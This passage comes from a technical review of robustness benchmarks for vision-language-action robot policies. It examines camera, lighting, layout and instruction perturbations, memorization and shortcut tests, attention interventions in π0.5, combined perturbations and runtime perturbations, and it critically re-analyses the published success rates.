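Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, tested a related idea by changing only the last part of a VLA, which turns the network's internal features into movement. VLAs usually express a movement in fixed coordinates, so reaching for a handle from the left and from the right produces quite different numbers. In their version, the model first predicts a rotation R_t, which defines a local set of axes, and then predicts the movement along those axes. The movement in fixed coordinates is

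Δx_t = R_t · Δx_local

where Δx_local is the predicted movement along the local axes. With this change, similar actions in different directions can share most of their numbers. The model scored 66.0% with a changed robot start and 69.7% with a changed camera.

Yang and colleagues compare these scores with 37.2% and 59.7% for OpenVLA-OFT and conclude that the largest gains come from the two geometric factors. That is true for the robot's starting pose, where the gain is 28.8 points. But the camera gain is only 10.0 points, less than the 12.5 points gained under lighting changes, where geometry shouldn't matter. Their OpenVLA-OFT figures also come from the 14,000 candidates, while they likely ran their own model on the released benchmark of 10,030 tasks. If so, the two sets of scores don't cover the same tests. The results support the explanation fairly well for the starting pose and less well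 for the camera.

Proprioception may contribute to π0's drop in performance, because a change to the starting pose makes its joint-angle readings unfamiliar as well as its images. NORA and UniVLA, which take only images and an instruction, do much better than π0 on this factor, scoring 41.1% and 50.3%. Plain OpenVLA is a counterexample, since it also has no joint readings but falls to 4.1%.

The size of the gap between the camera and lighting results depends partly on the ranges Fei and colleagues chose, because they had no common scale for matching a 75-degree camera move with a change in the colour of the light. The results therefore don't show that camera changes are harder than lighting changes in general.

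### How much a wrist camera helps

In its camera tests, LIBERO-Plus moves only the third-person camera. Comparing OpenVLA-OFT with OpenVLA-OFT_w, the version without a wrist camera, therefore shows roughly how much the undisturbed wrist view helps. Both start from the same pretrained model, use the same fine-tuning settings and score above 95% on clean tasks. When the third-person camera moves, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 59.7% of episodes and OpenVLA-OFT_w in 16.8%.

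The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Fei and colleagues downloaded OpenVLA-OFT's official weights but trained OpenVLA-OFT_w themselves, and two training runs can differ for reasons unrelated to cameras. The gap on the language factor is a rough measure of that difference, since a wrist camera has no obvious bearing on a reworded instruction. The two models are 8 points apart on the language factor, compared with 43 points on the camera factor.

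OpenVLA-OFT_m, another official version with a wrist camera, provides a second check because it was trained on a different mix of data. On the final benchmark, its camera scores differ a lot from OpenVLA-OFT's within individual suites, for example 70.2% against 38.9% on Object. But OpenVLA-OFT_w, which has no wrist camera, scores at least 28 points below both in every suite, so the wrist camera very likely accounts for most of that gap.

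The wrist camera is also associated with higher scores under image noise (by 25 points) and lighting changes (by 18). Scores under background changes are almost the same with it (92.4%) and without it (92.5%). When the robot's starting state changes, the version without a wrist camera does slightly better, 43.7% against 37.2%. That gap is too small to support a firm conclusion, but a wrist camera could hurt here because it moves with the arm, so its first images are unfamiliar too.

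A wrist camera alone doesn't make a model robust to camera changes. π0 normally has one and still scored 15.8% under these changes, while π0-FAST scored 66.4%. Fei and colleagues attribute both models' robustness to varied training data, but that can't explain the gap of about 50 points between them, since they share a core design and had similar pretraining.

A high camera score on LIBERO-Plus means that a model can work with one displaced camera while its other camera, if it has one, is in its normal position. The benchmark doesn't test misaligned wrist cameras.

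### How the order of factors compares with earlier policies

The camera results in LIBERO-Plus match those in Factor World, where the policies also worked from ordinary images, but differ from those in The Colosseum. The VLAs in LIBERO-Plus have far more parameters and training data than PerAct and RVT, but they don't rebuild the scene in 3D before choosing an action. The Colosseum's camera changes were also much smaller, so its contrast with LIBERO-Plus somewhat overstates the advantage of the 3D policies.

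In contrast, a new background hardly affects OpenVLA-OFT, although new table textures were hard for the policies in Factor World and reduced PerAct's successes by about a third. Pretraining on a huge variety of images probably explains part of this difference, since PerAct was trained on only a few thousand demonstrations in one room, but it can't explain all of it. Plain OpenVLA has the same pretrained image encoders as OpenVLA-OFT, yet its success rate drops from 76.5% to 25.3% when the background changes. OpenVLA-OFT_w, which is also limited to the third-person view, only drops from 95.3% to 92.5%. The main difference between those two is the fine-tuning method. OpenVLA chooses each movement one dimension at a time from 256 fixed values, whereas the OFT method predicts several movements at once, with continuous values.

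Changes in lighting hurt both 3D policies in The Colosseum. In LIBERO-Plus, most of the models with the largest losses under new lighting have no wrist camera. OpenVLA loses 72 points, NORA 57 and WorldVLA 50. Fei and colleagues attribute these losses to the lack of a close-up view, which lighting alters less. OpenVLA-OFT_w also lacks that view but loses only 27 points, so the fine-tuning method probably matters too.

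Distractors were among the most damaging changes in The Colosseum. In LIBERO-Plus, extra objects only slightly reduce the performance of π0, π0-FAST, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA, and most of these models' performance loss under layout changes comes from moving the target object. One reason may be that LIBERO's training scenes already contain objects irrelevant to the current instruction, while The Colosseum's had no distractors.

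Two gaps limit the comparison. LIBERO-Plus never recolours the target object, which was one of the changes that reduced PerAct's and RVT's performance most. There are also hardly any earlier results for the robot's starting pose. Only one of the six earlier suites that Fei and colleagues list varied it.

Newer models lose less performance, but many are still weakest when the camera or the robot's starting state changes. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0 succeeds in 60.8% of episodes with a changed starting state and 65.7% with a changed camera, compared with 94 to 95% for lighting and background changes. *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* reports that π0.5 is also weakest on these two factors, at 72.0% for the camera and 76.6% for the starting state. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) largely overcomes one of these weaknesses but not the other. It succeeds in 96.2% of episodes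 with a changed starting state, but only 60.9% with a changed camera and 58.4% with a changed layout.

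## Tests for memorization: removing, moving or contradicting what the policy needs

A drop in success when the scene changes shows that a policy is fragile, but not that it memorized anything. Suppose a bowl is moved 30 centimetres and the robot no longer gets it onto the plate. The arm may have gone to where the bowl stood in training, which would suggest memorization, or it may have gone to the bowl and fumbled the grasp because no demonstration covered a grasp there. Both episodes score zero, so the success rate cannot distinguish between them.

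A test for memorization needs a situation in which a memorizing policy and a perceiving policy would do different things.

| Test | Expected from a policy that replays a stored motion | Expected from a policy that finds the named object |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the target | Grasps at the empty place | Unclear, because no demonstration covers this |
| Put another object in the target's place | Grasps the other object | Leaves it alone, if it can tell the two apart |
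| Move the target | Goes to the old place | Goes to the new place |
| Ask for another object in the same scene | Fetches the usual object | Fetches the requested object |
| Give a blank or meaningless instruction | Does the usual task | Does the usual task if the scene gives it away |
| Black out all the cameras | Still succeeds | Fails |
| Join two known tasks in one instruction | Does one task or a fragment | Does both, if it can carry on from the first to the second |

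Moving the target or asking for a different object clearly distinguishes between the two hypotheses, but a meaningless instruction does not when the scene allows only one task.

### LIBERO-PRO

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO by changing the standard LIBERO tasks in five ways. They changed the colour, texture or size of objects, moved objects, reworded the instruction, changed the task itself, or changed the background and lighting. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 episodes per task. They used four official versions of OpenVLA, each trained on a different suite, and one version each of π0 and π0.5.

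Their most direct evidence of memorization comes from the task "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When they put a can of alphabet soup where the dressing normally stands, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing, the arm still reached for the empty spot and closed its gripper. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movements as before and reached for the dressing.

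The empty grasp is the strongest evidence of memorization among these observations. Nothing in the image marked the dressing's old place, so the policy must have learned that place in training, either as a fixed position or relative to the other objects. That the arm grasped at something is less surprising, since no demonstration teaches a policy to stop when an object is missing. The episode with the soup is weaker evidence, because a policy that looks for a container might choose the only one nearby. Zhou and colleagues present all of these as qualitative observations and don't count how often they occurred.

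They also measured success as the target moved further from its usual position. Success fell to zero beyond about 0.2 units for OpenVLA and π0, and at roughly 0.4 for π0.5. They don't define the unit. If it is metres, the models still succeeded sometimes with the target up to 20 or 40 centimetres away, well beyond the few centimetres of variation in LIBERO's training scenes. That would be hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that "even small offsets" send the arm back to the memorized place.

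The unit is probably metres, since later measurements are in centimetres. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved three objects from the Goal suite to new places and left the old places empty. They recorded the success rate and the "reach" rate, which is the share of episodes in which the gripper first closed on the requested object. The table gives reach and then success, in percent, for 40, 40 and 100 episodes per model.

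| Model | Moved under 20 cm | Moved 20–30 cm | Moved over 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5 / 0 | 2.5 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| π0 | 42.5 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| π0-FAST | 80 / 17.5 | 50 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| π0.5 | 100 / 47.5 | 55 / 57.5 | 24 / 6 |

π0.5's success rate can exceed its reach rate because the policy sometimes recovers after closing the gripper in the wrong place. When the object was moved less than 20 centimetres, π0.5 found it every time but still failed more than half of the tasks, so a memorized location does not explain those failures.

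In the final experiment of this group, the model could put a bowl on the stove and turn on the stove, but consistently failed when given one instruction to do both. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it stores fragments of action without understanding how they connect. The arm's starting pose may be a simpler explanation. Every demonstration of turning on the stove starts with the arm in its usual starting pose, but in the combined task the arm has just let go of a bowl. VLAs often fail from unfamiliar starting poses, so even a policy that perceived everything correctly might fail here.

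### How far "0.0%" goes

The LIBERO-PRO abstract reports that models scoring over 90% on standard LIBERO "collapse to 0.0%", but this happened only to some models under some changes. When objects in the Goal suite changed position, OpenVLA and π0 scored zero, while π0.5 succeeded in 38% of episodes. Zhang and colleagues later tested π0.5 with the same kind of change and measured 33.2% on Goal, 45.2% on Spatial and 16.6% on Object. They also measured 14.0% for π0 on Goal, where the LIBERO-PRO paper had reported zero.

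A score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the arm went to the old position. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, SmolVLA, a small open VLA, never completed a Spatial task with changed positions. But its gripper first closed on the correct object in 88.8% of those episodes, so nearly all of its failures came later. In the Object suite, by contrast, SmolVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-FAST closed on the moved object in at most 0.2% of episodes.

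Changes to the appearance of objects, the wording of instructions and the background reduced success less in LIBERO-PRO, though the results varied between models and suites. Zhou and colleagues attribute this stability largely to overfitting. This makes their argument hard to test, because they treat both lost and preserved success as signs of memorization. They are also inconsistent about language, since their introduction describes severe sensitivity to small rewordings and their results describe apparent stability.

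### Blank instructions, replaced goals and black cameras

Fei and colleagues ran several similar probes alongside LIBERO-Plus. To find out why rewording the instruction had so little effect on OpenVLA-OFT, they gave it no instruction. Its success rate on the Object suite hardly changed. They then replaced the target in both the instruction and the success condition, for example asking for tomato sauce where the original task was to fetch alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero. In nearly all the episodes they examined, the arm still carried out the original task, often competently.

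Replacing the goal in the instruction is a much better test than leaving the instruction blank. Fetching the soup is a sensible guess when there is no instruction, but a policy that follows instructions wouldn't do it when the instruction names tomato sauce and the sauce is in view.

Fei and colleagues also blacked out every camera image, and success fell to nearly zero across the models they tried. When they blacked out only the third-person image and left the wrist camera working, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes.

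This result rules out blind replay, in which a policy repeats a fixed series of movements whatever its cameras show. Objects in standard LIBERO barely move between episodes, so blind replay should often have worked in the dark. The result also contradicts one of Fei and colleagues' own conclusions, that some models rely on "bare memorization of the trajectory" rather than visual feedback.

Failure with black images does not rule out a milder kind of memorization, in which the policy uses the images to recognize a training scene and then follows the motion it learned for that scene. Such a policy would also fail, because it could not recognize the scene. A network may also fail only because a black frame is unlike anything in its training data.

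The wrist camera results have a similar limit. The close-up view was often enough to finish a task, but the objects were in their usual places, so the policy may have needed that view only for the last few centimetres of a familiar path.

In LIBERO-Plus, moving the target lowered several models' success rates far more than adding objects did. Fei and colleagues infer that models learn where a target usually is and not what it is. A model that can ignore extra objects must be identifying the target somehow, and its usual position is a plausible cue. But the success rates make this reliance on position look stronger than it is. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT first closed its gripper on the correct object in 87.7% of LIBERO-Plus layout episodes and completed the task in 72.6%, so in more than half of its failures it had gone to the right object first.

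### When a policy can afford to ignore the instruction

In three of the four LIBERO suites, a policy can ignore its instructions and still do nearly as well, because each scene appears with only one task. *LangForce* (2026), which presents a method for making VLAs use language, tests a model that sees the images but never receives an instruction. This model succeeds in 90.2% of Spatial tasks, 99.6% of Object tasks and 86.0% of Long tasks, compared with 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% for the same kind of model with instructions.

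The ten tasks in Goal share the same layout, so a model without instructions has to guess which one to perform. It scores 9.8%, compared with 97.4% for the model with instructions.

One of Fei and colleagues' findings is hard to reconcile with this. They report that a blank instruction significantly reduced OpenVLA-OFT's performance only on Long, which they attribute to longer tasks needing more guidance. Performance on Goal should have dropped far more. Either it dropped more than they suggest, or the policy could infer the task from some other cue.

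In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether a policy's use of language depends on the scene by giving OpenVLA-OFT instructions that conflicted with the layout. It followed the instruction in 97% of trials in a scene where only the instruction identifies the task, and in 0% in scenes where the layout identifies the task. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene scored 98% and 0%, respectively. The same network can therefore follow instructions in one scene and ignore them in another, depending on whether the task required them during training. Morgan and colleagues likewise found ACT insensitive to instructions in Colosseum V2.

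A policy that ignores a redundant cue performs no worse on the training data, so ignoring it is rational in that narrow sense. Xie and Alanwar point out that the human brain, in contrast, keeps using both senses when they carry the same information, and weights each by its reliability. A robot that did this would detect conflicts between the scene and the instruction.

Policies can also neglect visual cues. Xie and Alanwar added a visual tag identifying the task to every training image, but the policy never learned to use it because the instruction was already enough to fit the data.

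Some VLAs do depend on the instruction. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0, when told only to "do something", succeeds in 29.2% of Spatial tasks, 43.4% of Object tasks, 2.2% of Goal tasks and 30.2% of Long tasks. In LangForce, the model without instructions completes most of the tasks outside Goal from images alone, so the vague instruction must have disrupted π0 in some way. This doesn't prove that π0 understands instructions, because it could be using the instruction as a label for looking up a stored behaviour, and "do something" may match no label.

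### Two shortcuts

To distinguish these possibilities, Zhang and colleagues recorded where six VLAs first closed the gripper in five Object tasks. The six included TurboVLA, a small model designed for speed. In one test, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction. In the other, they left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it.

The second test works because LIBERO's designers put the target of each Object task in one of two fixed positions. An object that is clutter in the current scene may have been elsewhere in the demonstrations where it was the target. When the policy is asked for such an object, the arm can go to the current scene's usual target, to where the requested object was in those demonstrations, or to where it is now. The table gives the number of episodes for each destination.

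| Model | Episodes per test | Swap: moved object | Swap: old place | New request: scene's usual target | New request: requested object's training place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 0 | 200 | 167 | 30 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 0 | 199 | 3 | 191 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 197 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 42 | 121 | 36 | 157 |

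After a swap, five of the models behave alike, nearly always closing the gripper at the old place. The models differ in how they respond to the new request. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly follow the scene and ignore the words, as Fei and colleagues had observed. The three π models do respond to the words, but they go to where the named object stood in training, even though something else is there now. Zhang and colleagues call the first habit a scene shortcut and the second an instruction shortcut. In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that gives the right answer in training and the wrong one elsewhere.

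The π models' behaviour shows that VLAs do not always ignore language. It also explains why π0 does badly when told to "do something", since a policy that uses the instruction as a shortcut needs a familiar one.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, tested a wider range of changes and reached a similar conclusion. They labelled 381 episodes in which π0.5 faced altered tasks. The policy carried out the original task in 52% of them and a different task from the training set in another 15%. Including a few episodes that mixed known tasks, familiar behaviour accounted for 69%. The policy did what the changed task required, or nearly did, in 27% of episodes, and its movements became incoherent in 4%. A second person labelled 117 of the episodes and mostly agreed. For GR00T-N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, familiar behaviour accounted for 73%.

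Some of those changes, such as moving the target by 10 centimetres, were so mild that the familiar behaviour was still valid. When Chen and colleagues excluded these cases, the share of familiar behaviour for π0.5 rose to 87%.

In their most informative episodes, they swapped the requested object with another one and then shifted both from their usual positions. In all nine, the arm adjusted to the shift but went to the wrong object, which was now roughly where the requested one used to be. A policy that replayed fixed coordinates would have missed both objects. π0.5 was clearly using its cameras to steer, but it had chosen its destination based on where the requested object usually was.

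This explains why the policy fails when the camera images are black and why small displacements do less harm than large ones. It is fair to call this memorization as long as the word means a memorized choice of where to go and doesn't suggest that the arm moves without using the cameras.

### What happens inside π0.5

A policy that goes to an object's old position may have failed to find the object, or it may have found it and gone to the old position anyway. VLAs are built on transformers, which process each part of an input by drawing on the other parts, and attention is the weight given to each of those parts. To try to distinguish the two cases, Zhang and colleagues measured how much attention the words naming an object gave to the part of the image that contained it.

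After an object moved, the word naming it in π0.5 attended to it 6.4 times as much as to an average part of the image. In π0, π0-FAST, SmolVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, the ratio was between 0.8 and 1.5. Attention also follows the moved object in PaliGemma, the vision-language model that all three π models start from. π0 and π0-FAST had already lost this ability before fine-tuning on LIBERO, so their initial training on robot data probably weakened it.

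A network can attend to something without using it, so Zhang and colleagues also blocked parts of the attention. An instruction can influence π0.5's movements through image features that take up the object's name and pass on its location, or by directly reaching the part of the network that produces the movements. In 200 episodes with swapped objects, the normal policy reached the moved object 29 times, excluding cases where the object stood at another task's usual target position.

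- With the route through the image blocked, it reached the object 0 times.
- With the direct route blocked, it reached the object 64 times.

In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked, so the blocking doesn't damage the policy in general. It seems that π0.5 locates the moved object and that this already affects its movements, but the direct route usually brings the arm back to the old place. π0 never reached the moved object under either block.

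Zhang and colleagues then used these two effects to correct the policy while it ran. Each step of π0.5's flow matching applies an update v, which they replaced with

v′ = v + 5·v_image − v_direct

where v_image is the part of the update that disappears when the main camera's image features can't take up the object's name, and v_direct is the part that disappears when the movement generator can't read the instruction. Success on Object tasks with changed positions rose from 16.6% to 40.8% without any further training, while the score on standard LIBERO only fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. The true gain may be slightly smaller, because they chose the factor of 5 on episodes that partly overlap with the test.

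This is strong evidence that in some failures under displacement, π0.5 already has an ability that its behaviour doesn't show. But the correction doesn't help with the BBQ sauce, where the object's name draws barely any attention to the right bottle. This difference between objects isn't visible in the arm's behaviour before the correction.

Chen and colleagues used a cruder intervention, replacing π0.5's internal summary of its images and instruction with one from another task while it worked. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 episodes, compared with none in the control runs. It never completed the other task, which is understandable because the replacement also cut the policy off from its live camera images.

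### Is the data or the model at fault?

Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the demonstrations. If T is the task, l the instruction and s the scene, then in most LIBERO training data

H(T | l) ≈ 0 and H(T | s) ≈ 0

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the task once the instruction or the scene is known. Outside Goal, either one is enough to identify the task. Two very different policies then fit the demonstrations about equally well:

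π_ground(a | s, l) = π(a | g(s, r(l)))

π_lookup(a | s, l) = π(a | k(l))

Here a is the action, r(l) is what the instruction refers to, and g finds it in the scene. The function k picks the most similar instruction from training. Behaviour cloning therefore does little to favour the first policy, and more copies of the same situation don't help to separate the two. When Chen and colleagues increased the training data from 25% to 100% of the original demonstrations, success with swapped objects or changed tasks stayed at least 34 points below success on the clean tasks.

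Training on different situations does help. Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the same instruction required a different movement because the scene had changed, and trained on the matching examples together. π0.5's average success rate with swapped positions rose from 36% to 59%. On a real robot arm, successes at unseen positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40 attempts, with the same number of demonstrations.

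The policy must be able to see the variation, however. The first version for the Object suite mirrored each scene from front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the clean tasks fell from 94% to 24%, because the policy had to choose between two movements and could hardly tell which scene it was in.

The data is only partly to blame. A person who had watched 50 demonstrations with the soup always in one place would still look for it if it moved. Pretraining is supposed to give VLAs this background knowledge. π0 and π0.5 learned from the same LIBERO demonstrations, but π0.5 finds moved objects much more often, so differences between the models clearly matter too.

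The design of the network matters too. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained three policies on a real robot with equally ambiguous data. In one scenario, 16 demonstrations showed the robot rotating a carrot by 90 degrees and 16 showed it moving a banana back 5 centimetres. They then asked each policy to rotate the banana. π0.5 and OTTER, a VLA that keeps its vision-language model frozen, usually went to the banana and moved it back instead of rotating it.

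Tsagkas and colleagues gave one point for the right object, one for the right behaviour and one for completing the task. Over four such scenarios, π0.5 scored 38.2% of the points for new combinations and OTTER scored 30.6%. Both are close to the third that a policy would get for choosing the right object and failing at the rest. The team's own model, w²VLA, scored 91.7% after training on the same demonstrations. It takes the names of the object and the skill as separate inputs, and training drops its detailed image features half of the time, so it can't just learn to always move bananas back.

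That design handles camera movement poorly. Tsagkas and colleagues also tested w²VLA on LIBERO-Plus, where its success rate fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved. Rewording the instructions didn't lower the rate, because a separate language model had already turned each one into a standard command. The team had to supply the objects' outlines from the simulator because some of LIBERO's objects don't look like what their names describe.

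## Several perturbations at once, and perturbations during the task

Nearly all the results so far come from tests that change only one factor, and change it before the robot starts moving. In a real kitchen, a robot would probably face a new camera position, new lighting and unfamiliar clutter at once, and someone might move a bowl while the robot was reaching for it.

### All factors at once in The Colosseum

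Pumacay and colleagues found that success rates fell by at least 75% when they applied every factor at once. PerAct's fell by 81%, from 34.5% to 6.4%. The researchers suggest that perturbations therefore have "some degree of compounding effect".

The size of the drop doesn't show this, because many separate small losses also add up to a large one. Seven of the factors apply to all 20 tasks. If each independently removed the same share of PerAct's successes as it does when tested alone, 9.6% of episodes would still succeed. The other factors, which apply to fewer tasks, would lower that figure further, so the measured 6.4% is close to what the single-factor results predict. This check is rough because it multiplies averages over very different tasks.

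### The compositionality gap

Fei and colleagues studied combinations more carefully by testing OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of perturbations. They used six of the seven LIBERO-Plus factors and ran 2,000 trials on each factor alone and on each of the 15 pairs. They left out reworded instructions because the model largely ignores the wording, which would make its scores misleading.

For a pair of factors i and j there are four conditions. Let s00 be the success rate with neither factor, s10 with only i, s01 with only j, and s11 with both. Now suppose all four conditions have the same number of trials, and someone picks one successful trial at random. D_i is 1 if that trial had perturbation i and 0 otherwise, and D_j works the same way. The compositionality gap is the covariance of D_i and D_j among the successes:

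Δ_ij = p(D_i = 1, D_j = 1 | Y = 1) − p(D_i = 1 | Y = 1) · p(D_j = 1 | Y = 1)

where Y = 1 means that the trial succeeded. If S is the sum of the four success rates, the three probabilities are s11/S, (s10 + s11)/S and (s01 + s11)/S. Substituting these and multiplying out gives a simpler form:

Δ_ij = (s11 · s00 − s10 · s01) / S²

Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of clean episodes, 60% with a moved camera, 70% with image noise and 40% with both. Then S is 2.65 and the gap is

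(0.40 × 0.95 − 0.60 × 0.70) / 2.65² = −0.04 / 7.0225 ≈ −0.0057

The gap is zero when s11 = s10 · s01 / s00, which is 0.44 in this example. We would expect this success rate if each perturbation removed a fixed share of the successes, whether or not the other was present. The policy's actual success rate was 0.40, so the gap is negative, and the two perturbations together seem to reduce success more than their separate effects predict.

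Another reasonable prediction adds the absolute drops. The camera perturbation lowers the success rate by 35 percentage points and the noise lowers it by 25, so together they should lower it by 60, to 0.35. The policy did better than that. Statisticians often use a third scale for yes-or-no outcomes, the odds, which are the success rate divided by the failure rate. Multiplying the changes in the odds predicts a success rate of 0.16. With the same four success rates, the interaction is therefore harmful on one scale and helpful on the other two.

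### Is generalization "non-decomposable"?

Fei and colleagues found a negative gap for all 15 pairs and concluded that generalization is "intrinsically non-decomposable". The table compares their measured success rates, in percent, with the first two predictions, using OpenVLA-OFT's clean score of 97.1%. It orders the pairs by how far their measured rates fall below the multiplied prediction.

| Pair | Measured | Multiplying | Adding drops |
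|---|---|---|---|
| Background + camera | 37.7 | 50.6 | 46.0 |
| Background + noise | 51.1 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| Lighting + camera | 39.7 | 48.4 | 42.3 |
| Layout + noise | 44.6 | 52.8 | 46.2 |
| Robot start + noise | 22.2 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Lighting + noise | 54.0 | 60.5 | 56.5 |
| Layout + camera | 36.0 | 42.3 | 32.0 |
| Layout + background | 57.0 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Camera + noise | 36.7 | 42.2 | 31.7 |
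| Background + lighting | 67.1 | 72.5 | 70.8 |
| Background + robot start | 30.0 | 34.5 | 27.8 |
| Layout + robot start | 24.4 | 28.9 | 13.8 |
| Camera + robot start | 19.1 | 23.1 | −0.7 |
| Layout + lighting | 57.2 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| Lighting + robot start | 29.7 | 33.1 | 24.1 |

All 15 pairs of perturbations do worse than multiplying predicts, but only seven do worse than adding predicts. On the odds scale, all 15 do better than predicted. Adding can't be the right rule in general, because it gives an impossible negative success rate for one pair.

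Success under two perturbations together probably does fall short of the rate predicted by multiplying their separate effects. In Fei and colleagues' chi-squared tests, 12 of the 15 pairs differ significantly from that prediction at the 0.05 level, and the other three all involve lighting. Differences between tasks are unlikely to explain the shortfall. Suppose half the tasks are immune to both perturbations and the other half lose 50% of their successes to each. Starting from a perfect clean score, each perturbation alone leaves 75% success, so multiplying predicts 56% for both together. The true figure is 62.5%, because both perturbations affect the same tasks. If the same tasks are fragile under both perturbations, then pooling tasks pushes the combined success rate above the prediction, whereas the measured rates fall below it.

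But the shortfall is only 6.6 points on average and 12.9 at most. The single-factor scores therefore predict the paired scores fairly well, and subtracting a few points from each prediction would make it more accurate. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that robustness can't be broken down into separate factors, and the word "intrinsically" is too strong for results from one model.

Fei and colleagues also take the gap as evidence that the model's internal representations are entangled, but a much simpler mechanism could produce the same result. Suppose a grasp works as long as the gripper is within 2 centimetres of the right place, and each of two perturbations shifts it by 1.5 centimetres in the same direction. Either one alone is harmless, but together they shift the gripper by 3 centimetres and the grasp always fails. The success rates would then show an extreme interaction even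 though the position errors simply add up.

In Factor World, most pairs of factors lowered success little more than the harder factor did alone. In LIBERO-Plus, every pair lowered it by at least 9 points more than the harder factor did. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Factor World policies had trained on varied scenes and were less affected by each factor alone.

### Changes while the robot is moving

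*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a follow-up to LIBERO-PRO, adds perturbations that begin during an episode. It has 22 static perturbations, which are in place before the policy starts, and 20 runtime perturbations, which begin at a certain phase of the task. When the task is to put a bowl on a plate, for example, the bowl may move while the gripper approaches it, the plate may move after the robot has grasped the bowl, or an obstacle may appear on the way to the plate. Other runtime perturbations affect the cameras, the robot's commands or the wording of the instruction.

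The team tested 17 policies on eight LIBERO tasks, two from each suite. Static perturbations lowered the average success rate by 25.1 to 41.8 points, depending on the policy. Runtime perturbations lowered it by 16.7 to 32.5 points, with an average drop of 26.5 points across all policies.

The average static loss is about 32 points, so runtime changes caused smaller losses overall. They aren't necessarily easier in general, because the two sets contain different perturbations. The static set includes a change to command timing on which 15 of the 17 policies scored 5% or less.

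The team also compared static and runtime versions of similar changes. LingBot-VA, a model that predicts both how the scene will change and what the robot should do, succeeded in 56.7% of episodes when the receiving object started in a new place and in 29.2% when it moved during the task. With camera changes, it succeeded in 6.3% of episodes in the static version and 60.8% in the runtime version. The comparison is loose, because the size of a change is set separately for each task and a runtime camera change may last only a moment.

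Clean scores again predicted robustness poorly. FastWAM, another model that learns to predict the scene, scored higher than π0.5 on clean episodes (97.8% to 93.3%) but lower under runtime changes (70.1% to 73.8%).

### Do policies use what they see after a change?

To test whether policies react to runtime changes, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* froze the camera images just before each change. The freeze lasted one eighth of the steps the policy normally needs for the task. The table gives success rates, in percent, with live images and then with frozen ones. Anchor-Align is a VLA fine-tuned with a method meant to preserve robustness, and Cosmos Policy is built on a video generation model.

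| Change during the task | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Anchor-Align | FastWAM | Cosmos Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target moves | 5.4 / 0.0 | 50.4 / 41.3 | 16.3 / 16.3 | 20.7 / 23.8 | 21.7 / 15.0 |
| Receiving object moves | 24.3 / 3.8 | 76.9 / 64.4 | 38.2 / 30.0 | 17.3 / 13.1 | 26.9 / 20.0 |
| Obstacle appears on the path | 16.8 / 13.8 | 21.1 / 41.3 | 13.9 / 25.6 | 18.3 / 36.3 | 9.0 / 50.0 |
| Camera moves | 38.3 / 21.3 | 16.3 / 38.8 | 12.1 / 19.4 | 16.6 / 30.6 | 75.8 / 85.6 |
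| Lighting changes | 94.2 / 48.1 | 92.1 / 86.3 | 90.8 / 73.1 | 94.9 / 90.0 | 97.5 / 92.5 |
| Robot loses the object | 18.3 / 1.3 | 65.3 / 19.4 | 21.9 / 12.5 | 38.2 / 19.4 | 32.5 / 3.8 |

The last row gives the clearest evidence that policies use new images. In this test, the simulator takes the object out of the gripper and puts it somewhere else within reach. π0.5 completes the task in 65.3% of episodes with live images, but in only 19.4% after a freeze. Live images help much less when the target moves before the grasp, perhaps partly because the freeze is short and the policy can still see the new position once the freeze ends.

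The team summarizes the results with a feedback gain,

G = (S1,live − S1,freeze) − (S0,live − S0,freeze)

where S1 is the success rate with the change and S0 the rate without it. The average gain is negative for all five policies, from −4.1 points for π0.5 to −19.8 for OpenVLA-OFT. As the team points out, this doesn't mean that live images are useless after a change, only that they make less difference than in clean episodes.

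Even that conclusion depends on whether differences are measured in absolute or relative terms. G is the additive test again, since it compares two absolute differences. When the target moves, OpenVLA-OFT has a gain of −46.1, because freezing the images lowers its success rate by 51.5 points in clean episodes but only 5.4 points after the move. In relative terms, freezing removes 53% of its successes in clean episodes and 100% after the move, so by this measure live images matter more after the change.

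The strangest result is in the obstacle test, where four of the five policies do better with frozen images, and Cosmos Policy's success rate rises from 9% to 50%. Seeing an unfamiliar object may disrupt these policies more than the physical obstruction does. Alternatively, some obstacles may be temporary, and the freeze may slow the arm enough that they are gone before it reaches them.

LingBot-VA, which was not part of the freezing experiment, succeeds in about 92% of episodes with an obstacle on the path. The obstacle tasks are therefore possible, and the other policies' failures reflect their own limitations. When LingBot-VA loses the object, however, it succeeds in only about 1% of episodes.

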